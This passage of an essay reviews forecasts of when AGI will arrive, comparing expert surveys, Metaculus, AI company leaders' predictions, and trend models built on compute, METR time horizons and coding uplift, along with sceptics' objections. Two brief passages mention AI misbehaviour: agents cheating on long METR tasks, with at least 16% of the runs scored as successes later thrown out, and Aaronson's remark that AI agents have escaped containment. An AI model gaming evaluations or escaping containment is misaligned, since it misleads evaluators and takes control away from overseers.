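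The panel also forecasts what its members will say, which may differ from what will be true. This difference caused confusion over an earlier LEAP question. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the panel's first results, wrote that the average expert gave a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. In fact, experts had estimated that 23% of the panel would choose that scenario as the closest match to reality. An expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of their colleagues to call it rapid. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, a critic who writes as titotal pointed this out, and the institute corrected its report.

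The AGI question is less misleading, because its answer is the probability that a majority will agree AGI has arrived. But they may agree only some time after it arrives. When Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang announced in September 2026 that AGI was here, many experts disagreed, and they might argue similarly for a year or two about a system that did meet LEAP's conditions.

### Metaculus and superforecasters

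Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts, which it combines into one. Its main AGI question counts a single system that can do four things. The system must

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which expert judges who are trying to catch it out cannot tell it from a person;
- assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, when given a suitable robot body;
- average at least 90% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with at least 75% in each;
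- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, reports that in February 2026 the combined forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Both dates had moved two years later over the previous year, though in 2020 the median had been 50 years away. The February figures came before the large advances in mathematics and software later in 2026.

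The definition is too strict in one way and too loose in another. Robotics lags behind other kinds of AI, so a system that already did most office work could still fail the model car test. A system could also pass all four tests yet be unable to run a project for a month or come up with a new scientific idea. 80,000 Hours adds that the people who answer the question seem unusually interested in AI, and such people may be more inclined to expect AGI soon.

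In a separate 2022 study, 33 superforecasters used the same definition and gave a 25% chance of AGI by about 2048, nearly two decades later than Metaculus gave in 2026. Forecasters can therefore disagree even when they share a definition, though much of this gap may come from the four years between the forecasts. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of very successful forecasters who had followed AI more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. They too had moved their dates earlier since 2022.

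### The heads of AI companies

The people who run AI companies mostly give earlier dates. According to Digg, Shane Legg saw a 65% chance that his "minimal AGI", which needs only typical human abilities, would arrive before 2028. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, in 2028 or 2029. His standard for AGI is much higher than Legg's.

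Dario Amodei wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024 that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners could come as early as 2026, but might take much longer. Sam Altman wrote the same year that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, though he also said it could take longer. Three thousand days would put it at the end of 2032. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. This is not quite a forecast of AGI, because such a system might still be poor at other jobs.

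All five have reasons to give early dates. A company that seems close to AGI can raise money and hire people more easily. Also, somebody who thought AGI was 80 years away would be unlikely to start a company to build it. However, 80,000 Hours points out that company leaders see the next generation of models before anyone else does.

A purely commercial explanation is less convincing for Legg's forecast. In 2011, he wrote on his blog that he was leaving his prediction for human-level AI unchanged, with an average date of 2028. He had already co-founded DeepMind, so he was not a neutral observer, but he chose that date more than a decade before the recent competition for investors.

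### How the forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI in 2050, but people who make such forecasts have also made predictions about 2025 and 2026. Todd (2026) compared many of these predictions with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First major open mathematics problem solved by AI | About 2054 (researchers, 2024) | September 2026 |
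| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (LEAP experts) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

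Todd had been more optimistic about both benchmarks than most of the LEAP panel, so the typical forecast was further off than his.

The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked when AI would solve a problem as important as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a foundation offers $1 million each. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI produced a proof on one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes equations, and two months later Levent Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

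Researchers whose median was 2054 could still have allowed for an arrival in 2026, as the bridge forecaster allowed for an early one. But even people who thought about it more recently gave it low odds. Todd put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%. In the early LEAP results that Wladawsky-Berger summarises, the top quartile of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, while the bottom quartile gave 30%. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who got it right, though Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

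LEAP's forecast for task length went out of date while the survey was still open. When the institute sent out its questions on April 20, the best model could complete software tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% success. Experts expected that length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the measured length had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected over eight months.

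Todd concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, a good guess was six to 18 months. Applying that factor of one to three to Hassabis's estimate of two or three years would give a date between 2028 and 2035, although nobody has tested the rule over such a long period.

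Some of the leaders' predictions clearly failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known forecasts, five of which had been settled by September. It marks four of those as missed. Amodei had said that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025, Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The researcher Geoffrey Hinton had said to stop training radiologists because AI would soon replace them. The fifth forecast, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, came true.

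One success in five sounds much worse than Todd's "only a little" too optimistic. The site looks for the loudest predictions, which are likely to be among the most extreme, and it counts a forecast as missed whether it was off by three months or 30 years. Todd measures how late the event was. The size of the error matters to someone deciding when to prepare, because being a year early is a much smaller mistake than being 28 years late.

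The AI Futures Project also erred slightly on the early side in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that progress on the things they could measure had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they raised this estimate to about 75% in July. The scenario was too cautious about how much the largest AI company would earn, projecting $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

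Researchers' earlier answers show the same pattern as their answer on mathematics. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2022 they thought AI would not write simple Python programs until around 2027. In 2023 they changed this to 2025, though AI could arguably already do this by then.

Todd gives two explanations for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so he predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new trend continued. He also misread benchmark scores. Progress had been steady in proportional terms, so a jump from 2% to 4% was equivalent to a jump from 10% to 20%, not to 12%.

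### What a good short-term record shows

The record supports moving very late AGI dates earlier, but it doesn't by itself justify adopting company leaders' dates. If someone expected AI to reach a certain FrontierMath score in 2030 and it did so in 2026, their forecast for mathematics was several years too late. How far that moves their AGI date depends on what they think will take longest. If they think the last obstacle is learning a job over several months, faster progress in mathematics may hardly change the date.

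The forecasts in Todd's comparison also cover only about 18 months. They are not independent, because better models raise scores in both mathematics and programming and bring in more revenue. Five underestimates with a common cause are much weaker evidence about a forecaster than five independent ones.

There is a more basic difficulty. A result favours early AGI dates over late ones only if people with early dates thought it more likely. In symbols,

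new odds = old odds × P(result if AGI is near) / P(result if AGI is far)

Suppose people who expect AGI soon gave a result a 30% chance, and people who expect it late gave it 10%. If the result occurs, the odds in favour of early AGI should triple. If both groups had given it 10%, the odds should not change, however surprising the result was.

The available evidence seems to give little reason to change the odds of early versus late AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups predicted 2025 about equally well. Those who expected HLMI later did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Eli Lifland had a median AGI date of around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away. They could agree about next year's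 test scores and still disagree about what will follow.

Economic evidence so far does not favor early or late AGI forecasts either. Most forecasters, including people with early dates and people with late ones, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that there have been none.

Progress in AI research is a better test, because forecasts there differ widely. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecast that AI would probably meet a higher standard in 2027, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. As recently as August, its most optimistic forecaster had given this only an even chance of happening before 2029. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reports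 that experts now think superintelligence could also arrive as soon as 2027.

LEAP's experts gave their 2050 median in the spring, before that autumn's proofs and these revisions. Over the nine months to May, panelists who answered both times had already raised their estimates of how much AI would affect society by 2040, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did. LEAP's experts may therefore give an earlier date for AGI the next time the institute asks.

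## Forecasts calculated from trends

Some forecasters calculate a date for AGI instead of relying on surveys or prediction sites. They pick a quantity they can measure, work out how fast it is growing, and calculate when it will reach the level they think AGI requires. The arithmetic is usually simple, but people disagree about the numbers that go into it and about whether reaching the chosen level would mean having AGI.

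### Comparisons with the brain

The best-known early forecast of this kind started from biology. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, asked its employee Ajeya Cotra when human-level AI would arrive (Astral Codex Ten, *Biological Anchors*). Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020) forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much compute training such a system would take, then when somebody could afford that much.

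She assumed, very roughly, that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over the first billion seconds of life, or about 32 years, that comes to 10²⁴ operations. As an estimate of what an AI needs, this looked too low even then, because GPT-3 had already used about a third as much. At the other extreme, Cotra put the computation in every nervous system since nervous systems evolved at about 10⁴¹ operations. She spread her probability over these and several comparisons in between:

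| Basis for the compute needed | Weight |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 5% |
| A brain-sized network that learns from results seconds or minutes later | 20% |
| The same, with results hours or days later | 30% |
| The same, with results months or years later | 15% |
| A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| All of evolution | 10% |
| None of these | 10% |

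The last row, Epoch AI explains, covers the possibility that every comparison is far too low.

To estimate dates from compute requirements, Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. She also assumed that the largest training budget would be $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years, up to 1% of American GDP.

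If the system needs 10³³ operations with the algorithms of 2020, it would have cost 10¹⁶ dollars that year, when a dollar bought roughly 10¹⁷ operations. That is over a hundred times the yearly output of the world economy. By 2040, cheaper chips and better algorithms would each have cut the cost 256-fold, bringing it to about $150 billion, which is less than the largest budget expected by then, about $180 billion. Cotra repeated this calculation for every possible requirement and arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

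Algorithms improved much faster than Cotra assumed. Cunningham and colleagues found that the compute needed to match GPT-2 has halved about every nine months. Using that rate in the example above, with nothing else changed, gives 2031 instead of 2040. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later retrospective, credits Cotra with foreseeing the boom from scaling up models, but finds a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. By 2022, Cotra had moved her median to about 2040.

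Eliezer Yudkowsky objected on more basic grounds, arguing that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one needs can't be used to estimate the amount the other needs. The comparisons do differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, so the forecast depends heavily on how they are weighted. But the second half of the method, which projects how much effective compute money will buy, does not depend on biology, and later models have kept it.

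### Longer and longer tasks

METR's time horizons measure what AI can do instead of what goes into it. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of h, the curve that METR fits to its results puts its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, at

h ÷ 4^(1/β)

where β is the steepness of the curve. On May 8, 2026, METR put the 80% horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the best models' 50% horizon as 16 hours or more. Taking 16 hours, β is about 0.84, and on the same curve the agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

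A working month is about 167 hours. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes

log₂(167 ÷ 3.1) = 5.75 doublings

so the date depends on how long a doubling takes. METR gives different answers for different periods, and Faisal cites a newer one from The Information.

| Time per doubling | Where it comes from | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Models since 2024 | October 2027 |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | January 2028 |
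| 4 months | Models since 2023, rounded down | April 2028 |
| 7 months | Models since 2019 | September 2029 |

An early version of METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) projected that, if its results carried over to real software work, within five years AI would be able to do many software tasks that take people a month.

The starting value matters less than the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the April 2028 date by about five months. If METR happened to hire stronger people for the harder tasks, those tasks would look shorter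 than they are and the doubling time would also be wrong, but this possible bias remains untested.

A doubling of the time horizon may also represent different amounts of progress at different points on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had one of about an hour. Part of the very fast growth since 2024 therefore probably came from passing through the range where longer tasks are only slightly harder.

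It can't all have come from there, since growth continued above five hours. About five months separated the Mythos preview from GPT-6 Astra. At four months per doubling, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have grown to 38 hours in that time, close to the work week that METR reported for Astra in November. The check is loose because the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Cheating also distorts measurements of long tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers threw out at least 16% of the runs that had been scored as successes.

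### If the trend bends

Every date in the table assumes that the doubling time stays constant. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the forecast date for month-long tasks moves from April 2028 to November 2027. If each later doubling takes 10% more time, the date moves to October 2028.

There are reasons to expect the trend to bend in either direction. A person who can run a one-month project can often run a three-month one with much the same skills, so at some point longer tasks may stop being harder. AI could also speed up its own development. In the case where doubling times shorten, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months, and the horizon would pass every finite length by September 2029. This would mean that task length no longer limited the AI.

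However, developers achieved some of the recent gains by increasing the share of their compute used for reinforcement learning, which was very small at first. They can't keep increasing that share once it is large, and limits on power, chips and money may also slow growth.

The data so far can't show whether exponential growth will continue or level off. METR found that an exponential fits the time horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It did not fit an S-shaped curve, because the early part of one looks just like an exponential and small changes in the data would greatly change the predicted ceiling.

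### Month-long software tasks and AGI

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complains that people often share METR's chart to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work. The chart mostly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

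If growth is exponential in every field, even large differences between fields amount to fairly modest delays. A field where the horizon is 1,000 times shorter is ten doublings behind, which is a little over three years if the horizon doubles every four months and almost six years if it doubles every seven. These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that every field improves at the same rate, which is least safe where nobody can check answers automatically.

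Real work inside AI companies shows how much the choice of tasks matters. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated a figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI. Starting from that figure in October 2026, reaching a working month would take 9.3 doublings, which gives November 2029 if each doubling takes four months and March 2032 if each takes seven. Even these dates may be early, because Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

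Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* found a much smaller gap. It estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks at AI companies are only two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and that the gap is not growing quickly. The results probably differ partly because Redwood measured horizons at 50% success and Naam at 80%. Redwood also found horizons around 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check. The choice of tasks can therefore make the same models look years more or less advanced, and a forecast of AGI has to use the important tasks on which models are furthest behind.

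### Coding uplift

The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts the arrival of the Automated Coder, a narrower milestone than AGI. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The project at first predicted its arrival from time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change alone moves the forecast date about six months earlier.

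In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues switched most of their weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is u now, the Automated Coder needs U, and (uplift − 1) doubles every d months, the wait is

d × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1)) months

Kokotajlo's central estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling every five months, and 20 for the Automated Coder. The part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives:

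| Change | Wait in months | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift now is 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Uplift now is 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift now is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling takes 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Automated Coder needs 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| Automated Coder needs 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

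The required level is the hardest number to observe, but it affects the forecast least. This is the main advantage over forecasts based on time horizons, where reasonable people could disagree about whether a horizon of a month or several years was enough.

The uplift today matters more, and measurements of it conflict badly. METR thinks its own range of 1.04 to 1.2 is too low, while the figure of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported may be too high, because people are not very good at judging how long a job would have taken without help. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a compromise between them.

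The doubling time is also based partly on answers from Anthropic's staff, whose average rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The part above 1 therefore grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which is a doubling every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen this to 3.5 months because a new model, Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it to five months out of respect for colleagues who think growth is slower. The doubling time would be unaffected if staff always reported twice the true gain above 1, but it would be distorted if their exaggeration grew as the tools improved.

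An uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.5 months, which both make the date earlier, give a forecast of May 2027. An uplift of 1.2 and a doubling time of eight months give the start of 2031.

A newer experiment measures how much AI helps people instead of asking them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that newer models help more, at least on a job where progress is easy to measure. But the pilot study covered only one task, and nobody worked without AI, so it does not give the total uplift used in the formula.

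### The forecasters' own ranges

Lifland and colleagues also used a fuller model, in which uplift grows faster as AI takes over more coding tasks. They added a third method that extrapolates AI companies' revenue, then used their judgment to adjust the results. All their forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10% chance of an Automated Coder by | 50% by | 90% by |
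|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts use the same model and mostly the same data, but the dates by which they reach a 90% probability are 40 years apart. Lifland widened his range because he now thinks an earlier version of the model gave dates that were too early, and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. Halstead thought his version of the model was overconfident, and lowered its 70% chance by January 2030 to 60%.

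Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because he chose the inputs to all three, and the team admits it may have unconsciously favoured what it already believed.

An Automated Coder would not be AGI either. It could write all of a company's software while people still decided what to build, and it might be no use to a hospital. Halstead cites early results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at choosing between research ideas, on tasks with checkable answers. METR's November tests suggest that AI is weaker at work without such answers, since no AI designed an evaluation that METR's staff could use. The team forecasts the step from coding to AGI with a model of how fast AI would then improve itself, which involves uncertainty about diminishing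 returns.

### The record of *AI 2027*

The same group also published a detailed scenario, which offers another way to check its forecasts against the pace of real events. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years step by step, with one ending in which companies race to superintelligence and another in which they slow down. Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their medians were later. Many readers nonetheless took the title as a prediction that AGI would come in 2027.

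In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues found that events were moving at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 75% of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. Contrary to the scenario, China had not merged its AI projects into one, and the leading American companies had not reached the predicted level of security. The public also cared far less about AI than the scenario had predicted.

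An average pace can hide a large error in the most important measure. Naam calculated that the scenario's task lengths were 111 times those of real work at OpenAI and 114 times those at Google. If task lengths double every four months, real work is more than two years behind the scenario. In August, AI's speedup of AI research was also much further behind than the other measures, partly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of it for 2025.

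### The November revision

Three months later the authors reversed that last judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company's staff and internal data. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR spent 11 weeks on it and found that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined test score since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. METR's estimate of the acceleration was 1.9-fold, and it guessed that AI now caused perhaps 80% of the extra speed. The part due to AI is therefore

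1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speedup in research was five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Making engineers 1.7 times as productive would speed up research by less than that, because they would still have to wait for experiments. If research output rises only with the cube root of labour, engineers would have to be about five times as productive to achieve a 1.7-fold speedup.

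Even the most aggressive version of the August model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November, so the forecasters now think that a superhuman AI researcher, able to replace the best human team, will probably arrive in 2027. Their simpler extrapolations put its arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched METR's figure, the median arrival date was February 2027. They also give a 35 to 65% chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028.

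These dates depend heavily on one estimate about one company. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI accounted for the same 80% of that acceleration, its part would range from 1.08, hardly any speedup, to 2.5. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR chose between these estimates.

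Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks that some people are overreacting to the METR report, and that much of what it found was already clear from what Anthropic and OpenAI had said about their own progress. The AI Futures Project has so far mostly graded its own work. Sarma and colleagues want independent groups to test influential forecasting models as rigorously as scientists test climate models, by challenging their main assumptions and tracking the accuracy of their predictions.

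## Why some expect a longer wait

Many people think AGI, or its effects, will take far longer than the AI Futures Project expects. Some believe today's methods lack an essential ability. Others expect electricity, data or money to run short, or think test scores exaggerate how useful AI is. Still others accept that AI is improving quickly but think the economy will need decades to reorganise around it.

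### Abilities that current methods may lack

Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award in 2018 for his work on neural networks, considers large language models a dead end. LeCun argues that an agent can plan only if it can predict what its actions will do. Language models learn from text, which is much easier to predict than the physical world, so he thinks more training on text will never produce human-level intelligence. He left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which builds "world models".

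A world model is a function f that takes the current state of the world, s, and an action, a, and predicts the next state:

s′ = f(s, a)

A system that can predict the result of an action can plan by predicting repeatedly where different sequences of actions would lead, then choosing the sequence that ends closest to its goal. LeCun described planning in roughly this way in a lecture that Brown University (2026) reported. He called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS".

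Learning to make predictions from video is hard. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but even a picture of 100 by 100 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, which is too many to give each one a probability. A driver also doesn't need most of the detail in a scene, such as how each leaf on a tree moves. LeCun's models are therefore designed to predict objects and concepts instead of pixels, according to Fortune (2026).

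LeCun's favourite evidence is driving. In a speech in Seoul in October, described in IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. The teenager has also spent about 16 years watching things move, which fits LeCun's argument because those years could have supplied the world model.

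LeCun has been wrong about where the limits of language models lie. In 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, because no text explains it. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by early 2023. In July 2026 he called language models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as industrial video (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026), which also looks too strong. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, 2026).

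A robot that fails 39% of the time still could not do most manual jobs, so LeCun may be right that physical work will take much longer. How much that delays AGI depends on the definition. An AI that cannot drive could meet METR's definition, which covers only non-physical work, but not FAOL, which covers every occupation.

Learning on the job matters under almost any definition of AGI. An employee who hears or reads 150 words a minute throughout an eight-hour day takes in 72,000 words, or roughly 96,000 tokens. At that rate, a model that can take in a million tokens at once would reach its limit after about ten working days. It would then have to rely on notes, unless its developer retrained it. Notes work well for facts, such as which client prefers the telephone, but less well for skills, such as sensing which of 50 bug reports is serious.

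In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a speech at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) offers the hypothesis that people also improve how they represent a problem while they work on it, and can be better at it after a night's sleep. He found that most research on continual learning instead aims to stop models from forgetting old facts and skills when they learn new ones. He also said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that mark great discoveries. That claim has been harder to maintain about mathematics since September, when OpenAI produced its proof on the Navier–Stokes equations.

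Gary Marcus predicted around the start of 2026 that AGI would not arrive that year or the next. He also wrote that many people would agree that scaling had reached diminishing returns. That claim has held up poorly, since Todd found in October that pretraining, reinforcement learning, giving models longer to think and improving their scaffolds had all kept producing gains.

Marcus (2026) is now more careful, writing in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI's mathematical results could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or the product of clever use of Lean in a field where computers can check the answers. Outsiders cannot tell which, because OpenAI did not publish its procedure or failure rate. The best test is whether models improve at work that nobody can check automatically. METR found that models still fall short at designing evaluations but are improving, which gives Marcus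 some support.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed to panic once AI agents escaped containment and solved Millennium Prize problems. He complains that now that both have happened, people name a new milestone. Doing so can be fair, because someone who thought durable memory was essential in 2020 can consistently think so today. But people who have been wrong about several things AI would never do should expect others to doubt their next such claim.

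Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was a decade away, and Marcus (2025) cited him in support of his own view. But even if something essential is missing, the wait might be short. Researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT came out five years later. A new method for learning from experience might spread faster than that, since far more people and chips are now available to develop it, but nobody can say when someone will find one.

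### Power, chips, data and money

The compute used to train leading models grew roughly fourfold a year in the 15 years to 2024, a rate that cannot continue forever. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each input to training would allow by the end of the decade. Training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Limiting input | Largest training run by 2030 | Compared with GPT-4 |
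|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ operations | 10,000 times |
| Chips | 9 × 10²⁹ | 45,000 times |
| Data | 2 × 10³⁰ | 100,000 times |

At fourfold growth a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes about 6.6 years (log 10,000 ÷ log 4), so the trend would reach the power limit around the end of 2029. All three figures are very uncertain and predate most of the recent boom in data-centre construction.

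Text could run short earlier. Epoch AI estimated, also in 2024, that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that a model makes the best use of its training compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so for D tokens the compute is

6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3D²

With 300 trillion tokens, that is 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations, which the trend would reach in 2028. The table's figure for data is higher because it includes images, audio and video. Reinforcement learning needs problems instead of text, and developers can generate as many as they like where a computer can check the answers. A shortage of data would therefore slow progress most in subjects such as medicine and management, where answers are expensive to check.

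Reaching these limits would slow progress but not stop it. If compute grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, their combined effect grows 12-fold a year. If growth in compute then falls to 1.5-fold, the combined effect still grows 4.5-fold. That is about 60% as many doublings a year, so an advance that would have taken three years would take about five. The delay would be longer if researchers need ever more chips to find better algorithms, which could also stop an intelligence explosion.

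Money may be the nearest limit on AI progress. Marcus (2026) argues in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that AI companies use such similar methods and data that none can keep a lead, so competition pushes prices down while training costs rise. He cites a report that Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models cost $10 billion to develop. If that cost doubled every year, the models of 2030 would cost $160 billion. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun, who was raising $1 billion for his own company at the time, also warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise their prices.

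Investors became much more nervous that autumn. According to Marcus, by November 13 shares had fallen over six months by 29% at Nvidia, 35% at Oracle and 54% at CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Nvidia has financed many of its chip customers, so if both Nvidia and the banks become more cautious, those customers will have to build less.

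Marcus has warned about generative AI's finances since August 2023, but admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. Share prices also reflect expected profits, which differ from what models can do. The Nasdaq index fell by more than three-quarters between 2000 and 2002, yet internet use kept growing. Marcus argues that rivals quickly catch up with whoever leads, which would make profits thin even if every model were excellent. A crash would delay AGI mainly by cutting training budgets, which could add a few years to the forecasts.

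### Test scores and useful work

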